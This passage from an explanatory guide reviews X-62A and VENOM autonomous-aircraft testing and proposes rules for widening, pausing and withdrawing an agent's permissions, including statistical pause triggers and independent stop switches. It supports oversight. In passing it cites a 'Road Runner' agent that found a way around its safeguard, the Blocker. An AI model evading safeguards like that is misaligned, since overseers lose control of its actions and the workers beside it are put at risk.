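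Parallel tests added an outside developer's agent and new safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits the user sets. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that the teams finished all ground testing within three months, but doesn't report how many intercepts failed or how often a pilot took over. The next additions are a new radar and modern data links.

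Updates have stayed fast. Lockheed Martin, which tested a missile-evasion agent on the aircraft, says its engineers tested changes in hours and loaded them in the field (The Aviationist, 2026).

The Air Force is also extending the tests to other F-16s under a programme called VENOM. The first tests had begun by July 2026 (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes them as "human-on-the-loop", meaning a person supervises the agent and can intervene but does not approve each action. Early experiments still take place on the X-62A, while VENOM tests agents in more operational settings (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*).

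### When to widen, pause or withdraw permissions

The X-62A's agents gained freedom in steps, from simulated opponents to real aircraft and from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones. Designers of other agents can do the same if they write permissions narrowly. A hospital robot might have permission to carry linen at 1 metre per second, on one ward, at night, with a supervisor present. The designer can then relax each condition separately. If the robot gets a higher speed and a busier ward in the same week and then has a near miss, the designer won't know which change caused it.

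Before widening an agent's permission, the designer should have a record of the current version working without failures with the kind of people who will use it. The designer should decide in advance how many people to test, because stopping whenever the record looks good makes it misleading. A supervisor's takeover counts as a failure unless a later check shows it was unnecessary. The team should also show synergy, unless the designer has another good reason to use a team.

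The designer needs less evidence to pause a wider permission than to grant it, since a needless pause usually wastes only some time. Suppose earlier tests led the designer to expect one near miss per 100 hours. If near misses happen independently at that rate, the chance of four or more in 100 hours is about 2%, so four would be a sensible trigger for a pause. The designer should also pause the wider permission when the agent gets an update, when a different group of workers arrives, or when the logs stop recording properly. During the pause, the agent can go back to the last permission it passed tests for. The quick updates on the X-62A are a poor model for a team without an equally independent safety system, because such a team relies mostly on the agent's own behaviour for protection.

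Serious harm that the designer can't explain justifies withdrawing a permission altogether. So does any sign that the agent has found a way around a safeguard, as the Road Runner agent did with its Blocker. A failure of the safeguard itself is also reason enough, even if nobody was hurt, because the earlier permissions depended on it working. Whoever decides whether to withdraw a permission shouldn't need the agent's output to meet their own targets, and the workers beside the agent need a stop switch that doesn't run through its software.

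To get a permission back, the agent should first pass a new unit test that recreates the failure. The designer should then repeat the later tests, starting with the earliest one that should have caught the problem. For example, if a worker was hurt because the robot misread someone who froze, the designer would start with the test that uses scripted partners who freeze.
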